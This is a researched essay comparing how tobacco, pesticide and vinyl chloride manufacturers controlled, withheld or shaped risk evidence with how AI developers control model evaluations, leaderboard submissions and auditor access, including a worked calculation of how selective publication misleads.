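# Who holds the evidence of risk: chemical and tobacco companies compared with AI developers

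## How a company can control the evidence about its own product

Most evidence of a product's risks (test results, incident records and internal analyses) starts out inside the company that makes the product. The company has the product first, pays for the early tests and receives the complaints. Regulators, courts, customers and outside scientists then work largely with what the company passes on. Chemical and tobacco companies held this position for much of the twentieth century, and some abused it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recounts how tobacco companies campaigned in public to undermine the conclusion that smoking was harmful while their own research confirmed it.

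AI developers now hold a comparable position. Bommasani and colleagues, writing at the request of California's governor, conclude that the leading AI companies have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. They add that they are not attributing the motives of tobacco or oil companies to AI companies. A company gains this evidence by making the product, but companies may differ in what they do with it.

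### What the evidence looks like

The evidence on chemicals is mostly toxicity data, which measure what a substance does to cells, animals or people at various doses. *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (Mie and Rudén, 2023) describes the standard test for damage to the developing brain. A laboratory doses groups of female rats daily through pregnancy and nursing, then examines the offspring's brains and checks how the young animals move, startle, learn and remember. The test is expensive, and the manufacturer typically commissions it.

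In AI, the product being tested is a model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time; *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at a year behind the best. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them can run, inspect and alter the model. Many developers keep the weights private and offer access through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send requests and receive answers while the model stays on the developer's computers. An in-house evaluation is a test that the developer runs on its own model. A third-party evaluator is an outside body that tests the model or reviews the developer's safety claims. Developers often publish results of both kinds in a system card, which describes a new model's properties and risks.

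### Four points of control

A company can influence the evidence about its product by deciding which tests are run, who can repeat them, which results are released and who may discuss them.

A company's choice of test determines what the evidence can show about its product. Earlier studies of the pesticide fenamidone had pointed to effects on brain weight in one strain of rat, so the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked for a developmental study in that strain. Bayer submitted one in a different strain. The EPA asked for parts of the study to be repeated, but Mie and Rudén could not establish whether they were. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it decides which version of a model to give to testers. Public versions usually carry safeguards that block dangerous requests, so testers need a version with few safeguards to measure what the model can do. If the model's weights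 are secret, only the developer can supply one. Brundage and colleagues list such versions among the kinds of access an auditor may need, because refusals otherwise interfere with the measurement.

Repeating a test requires both the method and the thing tested. In 2016 four members of the European Parliament asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for the unpublished studies behind its conclusion that the weedkiller glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had called glyphosate probably carcinogenic. According to the General Court's *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019), EFSA released the raw data and tables of findings but withheld the sections on methods and the discussion of results, to protect the commercial interests of the companies that owned the studies. EFSA argued that the released material was enough for scientific scrutiny. It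 may well have been enough to recheck a calculation, but nobody can rerun an experiment without knowing its method. The European Ombudsman's notice of the ruling (2019) reports that the court annulled EFSA's refusal to release those sections.

Meta's Llama 4 ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, with an experimental variant that the public could not get. The public version lacked the variant's expressive, emoji-filled style. Meta had labelled the variant as experimental, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, but many users assumed that the ranking applied to the public version.

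A company knows a study's result before it decides whether to publish it. Mie and Rudén found 35 studies of pesticides' effects on brain development that companies had submitted to the EPA, all on pesticides that also had European files. Nine were missing from the European files, although EU law requires companies to include every study. When authorities obtained the missing work on one of these pesticides, abamectin, they lowered the doses they treat as safe for consumers. Some of its earlier uses, such as on apples, now face limits or an end.

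The AI example again comes from Chatbot Arena, and it concerns popularity, not safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. A developer could publish the best score and withhold the rest. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and LMArena, which operates the site, disputes the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that picking the best variant adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. LMArena does not dispute the selection itself. Its policy, public since March 2024, is to publish results only for models that the public can use.

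Finally, a company can use contracts or payments to stop employees, outside testers and injured customers from disclosing unpublished evidence they may have. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviews 68 works on corporate influence over science in eight sectors, including tobacco and chemicals, and lists secret payments to silence plaintiffs among the tactics. Brundage and colleagues note that outside assessors who see an AI developer's confidential material typically work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Some contracts let the developer remove passages from the assessor's report.

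### Four acts that critics run together

The charge that a company "hid the truth" can mean that it did not test its product, kept test results private, misstated them, or paid to create doubt about the evidence. These acts differ in intent and in how the law treats them.

If a company never runs a test, it has no result to hide. Outsiders can seldom tell whether it saw no reason to test or preferred not to know. Not testing breaks the law only if a rule requires the test. EU pesticide rules do not generally require the brain-development study, though authorities may ask for it when other findings suggest it is needed.

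A company that keeps a result private breaks the law only if it had a duty to report it. For pesticides in the EU, that duty covers every study, whatever it found. US law on industrial chemicals requires a company to report information when it points to a substantial risk, and this was the duty at issue over DuPont's chemical PFOA. Even a clear breach does not prove that a company meant to conceal a result. Bayer had sponsored the missing study of another pesticide, ethoprophos, but a different company, AMVAC, filed for renewal in 2016. In cases like this, Mie and Rudén could not tell whether the sponsor had failed to inform the applicant or the applicant had failed to submit the study. AMVAC's file did summarise the seven other studies of reproduction and development, which had all passed to it from Bayer. A general failure to hand over files is therefore unlikely, but this does not show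 who left out the eighth study or why.

Misstating a result is fraud only if the company knows at the time that its account is false. When the EPA evaluated the ethoprophos data, it found increased activity in male pups, a conclusion that the original study report apparently did not draw. The difference could come from bad faith or from the ordinary difficulty of interpreting noisy animal data.

A company can pay to create doubt about its product's risks without saying anything false. The research committee that tobacco companies set up in 1954 looked for genuine studies that suited the industry, then funded and promoted them. Funding research is lawful and often useful. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* credits corporate money with advancing many branches of science, and also describes how the sugar industry paid for work on a vaccine against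 tooth decay, which drew attention away from eating less sugar. The vaccine would have been useful. Such funding is objectionable because of its purpose, and evidence of that purpose is usually in internal documents that outsiders see only after a lawsuit.

### What one clean result is worth

Selective publication can mislead even when every published number is true, and a small calculation shows roughly how much. Suppose a product has a 50% chance of being harmful before anyone tests it. A test finds harm in 80% of harmful products and falsely finds it in 10% of harmless ones. The test therefore gives a "clean" result, one that finds no harm, for 20% of harmful products and 90% of harmless ones.

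Take 1,000 such products, 500 of them harmful. One test each yields clean results for 100 of the harmful products and 450 of the harmless ones. If the company runs one test and reports it honestly, the chance of harm after a clean result is

$$\frac{100}{100+450} \approx 18\%.$$

Now let the company run three independent tests on each product and publish a single clean result whenever it has one. A harmful product fails to produce any clean result only if all three tests find harm, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. So 48.8% of harmful products, or 244 of the 500, still get a clean result to publish. For harmless products the figure is 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%, or 499.5 of the 500. The chance of harm, given the published result, is

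$$\frac{244}{244+499.5} \approx 33\%.$$

The published study is the same in both cases, but a reader who knows about the other two tests should put the risk at 33%, while one who doesn't will put it at 18%. With ten tests, the correct figure rises to about 47%, close to what it was before any testing, because almost any product will pass at least once if the company tests it often enough.

A duty to report every test replaces the 33% with something far more informative:

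| Results of the three tests | Chance that the product is harmful |
|---|---|
| Three clean | 1% |
| Two clean, one finding harm | 28% |
| One clean, two finding harm | 93% |
| None clean | 99.8% |

If companies publish selectively, outsiders cannot tell the products in the top three rows apart. Full reporting exposes the product in the third row. It also helps the maker of the product in the first row, which otherwise cannot show that its one published result was typical. The numbers depend on the tests being independent. Three tests that share a flaw, such as an insensitive strain of rat, may provide little more evidence than one.

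Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, used a computer simulation of the tobacco industry's strategy to study the same mechanism. Simulated scientists test a new option that is slightly better than the old one, and policy makers learn from some of those scientists. A propagandist also sends the policy makers genuine results, but only those that favour the worse option. In many runs, the scientists became more than 99% confident that the new option was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse. The simulated policy makers do not correct for this selection. This perhaps underestimates real regulators, but they can hardly correct for tests they do not know about.

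A company that wants to mislead the public with its own experiments does best to run many small ones. If it spends a budget of 1,000 observations on one big study, the study will probably reveal the truth and leave the company nothing to promote. If it runs 1,000 studies of one observation each, it will get hundreds of results that support its position, which it can publish, and hundreds that don't, which it can withhold. A reporting duty that exempts small or preliminary tests would still allow this. AI testing seems especially vulnerable, since putting a set of questions to a model again costs far less than dosing another group of rats.

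The nine missing pesticide studies show that a legal duty to report studies can fail, because an authority cannot ask for a study it does not know exists. A later EU rule, quoted in EFSA (2020), requires a company to notify the authority "without delay" of any study it commissions to support an application, including the planned start and completion dates. Laboratories in the EU must also notify the authority. The authority then has a record of each test before anyone knows the result. Such a register does not make a company run tests, and it may even discourage testing, since the company cannot withhold the result of a new test. A reporting duty therefore works better alongside a list of tests that every product must undergo.

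### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

Some risk evidence should stay confidential. A full study report or a description of how a developer trained its model can contain trade secrets, which a rival could use without having paid for the work. In the glyphosate case, EFSA gave weight to the study owners' investment. Incident records may contain a worker's medical history or a user's private conversations with a chatbot. Some AI findings, such as a precise account of how to get past a safeguard, would also help attackers. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers already withhold details of how they think a model could contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

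The same reasons can also be used to withhold results that are merely embarrassing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) says that developers may be reluctant to reveal stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. An outsider who receives only a refusal cannot tell whether the withheld information is dangerous or just embarrassing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that protecting trade secrets sometimes requires limits on disclosure, but notes that those limits make it harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study the systems. Developers can share evidence without publishing all of it. Companies routinely open confidential records to financial auditors and prospective buyers under controlled terms, and Anthropic has shared internal material with METR, an outside evaluator, which put its own questions to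 the company about the risks of its models.

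## Tobacco companies' own studies and the research they paid for

In December 1953 Ernst Wynder, Evarts Graham and Adele Croninger published *Experimental Production of Carcinoma with Cigarette Tar*, a mouse experiment that alarmed the American cigarette companies. The researchers used a machine to smoke cigarettes and trap the tar, which they dissolved in acetone and painted on the backs of mice three times a week. They painted a second group with acetone alone. About 44% of the tarred mice developed skin cancer, and none of the mice given only acetone did. In a 1956 follow-up, *Experimental Production of Cancer with Cigarette Tar*, Wynder, Lupberger and Grener studied differences between strains of mouse, using a machine that smoked 100 cigarettes at a time with a two-second puff every 18 seconds.

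The mouse result showed that the tar itself could cause cancer in an animal, although a mouse's back is a poor stand-in for a human lung. The earlier evidence came largely from comparing the smoking habits of cancer patients with those of other people, so a sceptic could argue that something else about smokers explained the difference.

Any laboratory could buy cigarettes and mice and repeat the experiment. *Biological Tests for Carcinogenic Action of Tar from Cigarette Smoke* (Hamer and Woodhouse, 1956) reported no effect in a small series of tests in Birmingham, and noted that all the positive evidence came from one group in one country. Three other groups had confirmed the positive result by late 1959, according to *Incomplete Carcinogens in Cigarette Smoke Condensate* (Roe, Salaman and Cohen, 1959). A researcher at the British tobacco manufacturers' own laboratory contributed an appendix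 to that paper. Scientists had some grounds for doubting the mouse experiment in 1954, but most of those grounds were gone by 1960.

### The Frank Statement

In December 1953, before the replications appeared, the presidents of Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco met and jointly hired a public relations firm, according to *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), a D.C. Circuit ruling that upheld most of a fraud judgment against the industry. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that John Hill, who ran the firm, convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it.

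The tobacco companies also agreed not to compete on health. No company would suggest that its filters or its choice of tobacco made a brand less likely to cause what the firm's planning memo called "you-know-what". Normally, a company with evidence that its cigarette was safer than a rival's would advertise it, and the rival would respond with its own tests. The agreement removed this reason to publish evidence. Decades later, the companies disputed in court that they had made this agreement.

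On January 4, 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They said that nobody had proved that smoking causes lung cancer, that cigarettes were not harmful to health, and that the question needed more research. They promised to pay for that research, put a scientist of unimpeachable integrity in charge of it, and appoint an advisory board of scientists with no stake in the industry.

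In 1954 the claim about proof was at least arguable. Judge Gladys Kessler, who tried the fraud case, accepted in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that scientists had reached no consensus before the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. But the companies kept calling the matter an "open question" for more than forty years, long after their own staff had stopped treating it as one. In 1953 Claude Teague, a Reynolds scientist, compiled a report on the large volume of material that "indicted" smoking. He recalled that company lawyers said it should not circulate, according to an internal memo described in the Los Angeles Times' *RJR Lawyers Quashed Research, Memo Says*. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote privately that nicotine is addictive. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats the document as evidence that top executives knew of smoking's dangers by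 the early 1960s.

Keeping Teague's report secret hid what Reynolds knew, which became important when the government set out to prove fraud. It did not withhold any results from scientists, because Teague was summarising other people's research.

### Who chose the research

In 1954 the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. University scientists applied to it for grants, and its advisory board chose which to fund. Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the companies' fullest defence, counts 1,335 grants worth over $300 million by 1999, awarded to nearly 1,200 scientists who produced at least 6,400 publications. Grant holders were free to publish what they found, and some reported links between smoking and disease. Surgeon General's reports and a federal drug regulator's document cited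 council-funded work hundreds of times. Allan Brandt, the historian who testified for the government, agreed under cross-examination that the board had always decided what to fund.

Even if all of this is true, the programme could still have served the industry's purpose. The government complained that the council avoided the central question of whether smoking causes disease. Sheldon Sommers, the council's scientific director from 1981 to 1987, testified that relevance to smoking and health was not the primary factor in rating applications, and that scientific merit counted as much or more. The companies saw nothing fraudulent in that, and taken alone it isn't. But a sponsor can pay for excellent biology for decades without interfering with any result, while still telling the public that the research is under way.

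Lawyers sometimes tried to steer the grants. In 1978 Sommers, then on the board, protested against legal advice not to fund a study of nicotine's effect on the central nervous system, and suggested renaming the body the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". Two months later the council funded the study, and the companies cite the episode as proof of the board's independence. It shows that the scientists could win, but also that lawyers were advising on which questions were safe to ask. One successful protest does not indicate how many applications failed without a protest.

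The council also paid a contract laboratory, Microbiological Associates, to find out whether mice that inhaled smoke would develop lung cancer. In January 1979 Thomas Osdene, a Philip Morris scientist, complained that the programme's main mission "seems to be to prove that smoking causes cancer". In mid-1980 the board turned down a third long study, and the government accused the companies of cutting off promising work. The companies answered that the first study had produced no lung cancer, that the council paid for the second to run its full course, and that nobody had shown that the board ever saw Osdene's memo. The council printed the laboratory's final report in full in 1984, but with a foreword that one of the laboratory's scientists later called seriously misleading. In 1986 the laboratory's scientists published their view that smoke was weakly carcinogenic in mouse lungs, and the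 council paid for their time writing it up. The case for suppression looks weak here, but Osdene's memo is still damaging, because it shows that a scientist at one of the sponsoring companies thought it a misuse of the money to pursue the question the Frank Statement had promised to investigate.

From 1966 to 1990 the council ran a smaller programme of "special projects", over which the advisory board had no say. In their brief, the companies describe these as high-quality studies by independent scientists, funded "for litigation and regulatory purposes". The D.C. Circuit, summarising the trial evidence, said the projects were meant to produce favourable results, and witnesses for use in lawsuits. Both accounts tie the funding to litigation. The companies say they asked recipients to write "Special Project" when acknowledging the funding, to avoid confusion with the ordinary grants, but few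 readers of a medical journal can have known what the words meant.

Running research through lawyers could also keep it out of court, because US law protects a client's confidential communications with its lawyers. In a 1992 opinion that PBS has put online, Judge H. Lee Sarokin described evidence that the companies had diverted research likely to show smoking was harmful into special projects and used this protection to hide it. An appeals court set the ruling aside that year and took Sarokin off the case for the appearance of bias, so the ruling does not count as a finding against the companies. Leaked documents later supported part of the charge. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of those documents, concluded that lawyers helped select the industry's outside projects and that scientific merit played little part in the choice.

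### "Doubt is our product"

The most quoted sentence in the industry's files comes from a nine-page 1969 document titled "Smoking and Health Proposal". Some accounts credit the document to R.J. Reynolds, probably because Brown & Williamson later became part of Reynolds, but the archive's record, reproduced in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, places it in the Brown & Williamson collection. The record also classes it as a presentation or meeting material, so it is evidence that somebody proposed the idea to colleagues, but not that the company's directors adopted it.

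A less famous memo is better evidence of policy because it describes what the industry had already done. In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the companies' joint publicity body, told its president that the industry had used a single strategy for nearly twenty years. The strategy was "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", and Panzer listed encouraging objective research as part of it. Kessler quoted the passage about creating doubt in her findings, and SourceWatch reproduces it. The strategy is an example of funded doubt, which is research or publicity that an industry pays for to make the evidence of harm look unsettled.

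### What the companies learned in their own laboratories

University scientists could publish their results. Company scientists needed permission.

Joseph Bumgarner joined Reynolds in 1967 to study whether smoking caused emphysema, a disease that destroys the air sacs of the lungs. The laboratory forced mice, rats and rabbits to inhale smoke through tubes in the nose or throat. Bumgarner testified that in March 1970 the company abruptly ordered the 26 members of the research division to hand their notebooks to the legal department, then fired them all. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Says Reynolds Feared Test Results* (1996) reports that Bumgarner suspected Reynolds did this because a court could demand whatever the laboratory produced. Reynolds's lawyer replied that most of the division's work was for the company's other businesses, and that the need for it had shrunk after Reynolds sold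 a subsidiary and dropped a planned acquisition. The lawyer also said that the emphysema research had yielded no major breakthrough and that others had pursued similar studies.

In the memo *R.J. Reynolds Biological Research Program*, Weissbecker (1969) told colleagues at Philip Morris about a conversation with a Reynolds scientist at a council meeting that December. Reynolds had exposed rats to the smoke of up to 500 cigarettes and produced emphysema. So Reynolds had a positive result three months before it closed the laboratory, and a competitor knew about it while the public did not. The timing fits Bumgarner's suspicion but doesn't prove it, since the business reasons for the closure may also have been true. A company closing a surplus laboratory would collect the notebooks, but it is less obvious why it would give them to its lawyers.

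Philip Morris did much of its animal testing abroad. In 1971 it bought INBIFO, a contract laboratory in Cologne. *Philip Morris Toxicological Experiments with Fresh Sidestream Smoke* (2005), by Suzaynne Schick and Stanton Glantz, reconstructs some of the laboratory's work from company documents. During the 1980s the laboratory tested sidestream smoke, which drifts off the burning end of a cigarette and makes up most of the smoke bystanders breathe. Per gram of particles, fresh sidestream smoke was about four times as toxic when inhaled as the smoke that smokers draw in. Philip Morris did not publish the experiments. The main US law on industrial chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, did not require the company to report them, because Congress had exempted tobacco.

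Company research was also ahead of outside science on "low tar" cigarettes. Smokers who switch to them compensate for the reduced nicotine by puffing more often, inhaling more deeply, or covering the ventilation holes with their fingers or lips, so they take in much more tar than advertised. Internal documents from the late 1960s and early 1970s showed that the companies understood this, and the D.C. Circuit noted evidence that for some time they understood it better than regulators or public health researchers did. Meanwhile, they marketed the brands to reassure people who were worried about their health.

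This knowledge was a legal risk for the companies. The D.C. Circuit held that a court may infer an intent to defraud from a pattern of company research that supports one conclusion. The rule is sensible, since a company that has repeatedly found the same thing can hardly claim ignorance. But a cautious lawyer could also see it as a reason to stop the research, unless another law requires the tests. In 1984 Philip Morris ended its scientist Victor DeNoble's nicotine research, which became public only in congressional hearings a decade later.

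### The reviews of passive smoking

By the 1980s the argument had moved to secondhand smoke, which the companies believed could decide whether the industry survived. According to the D.C. Circuit, internal documents showed that the companies lacked "objective science" to support their position and feared what their own studies might find. They created another joint body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, to fund research that would appear independent.

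Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, measured how far authors' industry ties went along with their conclusions. They collected 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995, each a summary of the existing research on passive smoking. Of these, 39 (37%) concluded that it was not harmful. The split by affiliation was stark:

| Authors of the review | Reviews | Concluded "not harmful" |
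|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| Without such ties | 75 | 10 (13%) |

The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 29 to 2 in the first group and 10 to 65 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of

$$\frac{29/2}{10/65} \approx 94.$$

After adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review, Barnes and Bero estimated that the odds of finding no harm were 88 times as high for industry-linked reviews as for others. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 16 to 477, because only two of the industry-linked reviews found harm. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with industry ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm, which confuses odds with probabilities. Industry-linked reviews found no harm in 94% of cases, compared with 13% for the others, a ratio of about seven. That is still a large difference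 between reviews of the same body of research, and none of the other factors, including article quality, predicted the conclusion.

The study cannot show that money changed anyone's mind. The companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the evidence, just as the propagandist in Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner's simulation sought out favourable results. This makes little difference to readers of the reviews, because either way the journals contain more doubt than scientists without industry funding would have written. Readers needed to be told who had paid, but the BMJ reported that three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding.

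### How the documents came out

Outsiders learned most of what they know about these decisions from lawsuits and leaks. The Yeaman memo was among the papers that Merrell Williams took from a law firm working for Brown & Williamson. Those papers reached the internet through a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

The State of Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross sued the industry in 1994 and demanded its internal files in bulk. The companies claimed legal privilege over many of them. Privilege does not protect communications that further a crime or fraud, so the court appointed a special master to examine the claims. The Minnesota District Court's *Report of Special Master* records that he held hearings in July 1997. He recommended releasing some of the disputed papers. When the companies settled in May 1998, they agreed to open a document depository in Minneapolis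 to the public. That November they signed the Master Settlement Agreement with most other US states. It required them to post their litigation documents online and to dissolve the research council, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million tobacco company documents.

The archive has gaps, some of them deliberate. One Reynolds scientist wrote by hand that he had "destroyed reports and letters for legal reasons". During the federal case, eleven senior Philip Morris executives broke a court order to preserve documents. The judge barred all eleven from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. The company said employees had deleted emails by accident.

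### The judgment and what followed

The federal government had sued in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law aimed at organised crime that also allows civil suits. It had to prove a scheme to defraud, carried out by mail or wire. The trial lasted nine months and included evidence from 246 witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 Kessler found for the government on most of the alleged schemes. *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (Blackstone Today, 2009) reproduces her finding that over about fifty years different defendants, at different times, had "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents. The D.C. Circuit upheld the verdict against the manufacturers. It also confirmed that a half-truth can be fraud if a company means it to mislead, which matters for any industry that makes selective statements.

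The companies argued that they had kept every promise in the Frank Statement, that their public statements were opinions held in good faith, and that the statements had not affected anyone's decision to buy cigarettes. In suits by individual smokers, they made a related claim, which Robert Proctor, a Stanford historian, summarised in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) as "everyone knew but no one had proof". Both parts of that claim can be true, since people can suspect a danger before scientists establish it. But the companies had spent decades telling smokers that their suspicions might be wrong, and it is hard to see why they would have paid for that if it made no difference to anyone.

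Winning the case brought the government little money. An earlier appeal had ruled that RICO lets a court prevent future violations but not take back past profits, and Kessler complained that this limited what she could order. She imposed only minor sanctions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. But Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006) notes that her order required the companies to keep their litigation documents public for another 15 years. The order also barred them from rebuilding the dissolved research bodies under other names.

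The release of the tobacco companies' internal files revealed more about the companies than about smoking. Independent scientists had established the link with lung cancer by 1964 without seeing those files, because they could study smokers and buy cigarettes. The files added proof of what the companies knew and intended, which other plaintiffs could use. Company research was ahead on low-tar cigarettes and sidestream smoke, so earlier disclosure might also have changed the science on those subjects and the advice that smokers and their families received.

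The industry continued to take part in scientific debate after the judgment. Nearly a decade later, the Center for Public Integrity's *Philip Morris uses chemical industry consultants to perpetuate light cigarette myth* described the company as still contesting the evidence on light cigarettes. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* documents the involvement of British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International in scientific events. Kessler had also ordered the companies to publish corrective statements about smoking in newspapers and on television. After years of appeals, the statements ran in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. This was more than sixty years after the Frank Statement.

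## Vinyl chloride and Industrial Bio-Test: hidden results and faked tests in the 1970s

Vinyl chloride was harder for outsiders to investigate than cigarettes, because the people who breathed the most of it worked in chemical plants, and their employers controlled the medical records. Manufacturers use the gas to make PVC, the plastic in pipes, floor coverings and food packaging. Until the mid-1970s, they also used it as a propellant in aerosol hairspray and insecticide.

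From 1954, American plants followed a limit of 500 parts per million (ppm) for vinyl chloride in air. *Vinyl chloride*, by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, reports that a consultant to Union Carbide noted in 1959 that the limit rested on one guinea pig study from the 1930s. Dow Chemical's toxicologists found liver changes in animals at lower levels, published the results in 1961 and recommended 50 ppm. The volunteer body that set workplace limits then proposed 50 ppm, but after companies objected at a meeting in 1966, it put off the change despite the published results.

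The companies were more guarded about evidence from their own employees. In 1964 John Creech, a doctor at the chemical company B.F. Goodrich, found four workers with acroosteolysis, a painful disease that dissolves the bones of the fingers. Goodrich asked another plant's doctor to look for cases "as quietly as possible". The Manufacturing Chemists' Association (MCA), the industry's trade body, paid the University of Michigan to study the disease. A 1969 draft warned that the 500 ppm limit might not protect workers and called for enough ventilation to keep levels below 50 ppm. An MCA committee voted seven to three against accepting it. The paper published in 1971 said the cause was unknown and left out the warning about the limit.

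### Tumours in rats

P. L. Viola, the company doctor at an Italian PVC plant owned by Solvay, tried to reproduce the bone disease in rats. The animals breathed 30,000 ppm of vinyl chloride for four hours a day, five days a week, for a year. They did not develop the disease, but after ten months 70% had malignant tumours of the skin and lungs. Viola reported this at a cancer congress in Houston in May 1970 and published it the next year. The concentration was 60 times the American workplace limit, so the obvious next step was to test lower doses.

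Cesare Maltoni, who directed a cancer institute in Bologna, began testing vinyl chloride on animals in July 1971. Four European producers (Montedison, ICI, Solvay and Rhône-Progil) paid part of the cost. Maltoni exposed separate groups of animals to different concentrations to measure how the risk changed with the dose. He also let the animals live out their natural lives, which gave slow-growing tumours time to appear. The project eventually used more than 7,000 rats, mice and hamsters.

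By late 1972 Maltoni had found cancers in rats exposed to 250 ppm of vinyl chloride, half the legal limit for American workers. Some were angiosarcomas of the liver, a cancer of the blood vessels so rare that the United States had only 20 to 30 cases a year. Later groups of rats developed tumours at 50 ppm. *Vinyl chloride carcinogenesis* (Duck, 1975), a summary by a BP scientist, gives this as the lowest level for the confirmed effect.

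### The secrecy agreement

In exchange for Maltoni's early results, the American companies pledged in October 1972 to hold the information "strictly in confidence" until the European sponsors consented to its release, according to the industry documents excerpted in PBS's *The Program*. At a meeting in Washington that November, an ICI representative refused to discuss the results until everyone had cleared the note paper from the tables.

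John Edsall, a Harvard biochemist, criticised the agreement in a report on scientific freedom. The MCA's Albert Clark replied in a letter to *Science* (1975) that such agreements were common, that unfinished results belong to the laboratory until it has evaluated them, and that nobody had intended to withhold adverse data. Clark described normal research practice fairly, and early results are sometimes wrong, but the companies treated these results as certain enough to act on. In February 1973 an Ethyl Corporation employee recorded that "all agreed" that the results showed a carcinogenic effect at around 250 ppm. Companies were also discussing whether to stop selling the gas for aerosols. According to a Union Carbide memo, compensation laws limited what a company owed its own workers, whereas a seller of propellant had "essentially unlimited liability to the entire U.S. population". By July,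 Dow and Ethyl had left the aerosol market. The companies were using the evidence to limit their legal liability months before they shared any of it with the US government.

### What the government heard in July 1973

On January 30, 1973, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body that recommends workplace limits, published a request for information on 23 hazards, including vinyl chloride. The MCA's members disagreed about how to respond. One letter that March cited a "moral obligation" not to withhold significant information from the government. According to Clark, the MCA asked the Europeans in April to join it in briefing the authorities. Yet an MCA document from May advised members not to volunteer information about the European project, though they could not deny knowing about it if asked. Ten days later, a Union Carbide employee warned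 that the March letter "could be construed as evidence of an illegal conspiracy" if the information never reached the government. The phrase later became famous as a chapter title, without the condition, but in context it reads more like an argument for disclosure.

The two sides met on July 17. Soffritti and colleagues, who rely heavily on the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, write that the industry told NIOSH about Viola's tumours at 30,000 ppm but not about the cancers at 250 ppm. However, *Vinyl Chloride Research Program* (Best, 1973), the MCA's confidential notes, records that ICI's David Duffield gave 250 ppm as the lowest level at which tumours had appeared, in answer to a NIOSH scientist's question. In 1974 NIOSH staff could not confirm this from their own notes or memories. That July, William Lloyd wrote in a letter that, as far as he could determine, nobody at NIOSH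 had known of the findings before January 22, 1974.

Best's version is probably right about the number. He sent the notes out within three days, half a year before the industry had any worker deaths to explain, and the recipients included people who had been at the meeting. But the notes also show that NIOSH could have learned little from it. Duffield said that the animal programme had "produced some tumors", that nobody had drawn firm conclusions, and that a thorough examination of ICI's employees had found no sign of a hazard. The notes mention neither Maltoni nor the liver. Such a statement could mislead even if it was accurate, like the half-truths in the tobacco case. Two days later a Union Carbide employee wrote that the presentation had "materially lessened" the chances of "precipitous action by NIOSH".

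Maltoni had already shown a table of the results at a conference in Bologna in April 1973. Clark pointed out that Umberto Saffiotti of the US National Cancer Institute was there and later discussed them with Maltoni. Saffiotti also wanted a fuller report first. This weakens the claim that the companies alone kept the government uninformed, but a scientist at a conference could not tell NIOSH what the manufacturers had privately concluded.

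### Worker deaths and a new limit

On January 22, 1974, Goodrich told the government that it was investigating the deaths of three workers from liver angiosarcoma at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky. It told the press the next day. Creech, who had found the hand disease ten years earlier, had in fact identified four deaths since 1968. A rough calculation shows why nobody could put this down to chance. The United States had about 210 million people and 25 cases a year, so a plant with 500 workers should have expected, over six years,

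$$500 \times 6 \times \frac{25}{210{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0004 \text{ cases}.$$

Clark argued that in July 1973 the type of tumour had no special significance, because nobody had yet reported a human case. But two of the Louisville workers had died by 1971. A doctor who knew that rats were getting liver angiosarcoma would have known to look for deaths from it in the plant's records, whereas an ordinary count of cancers might never have revealed the pattern.

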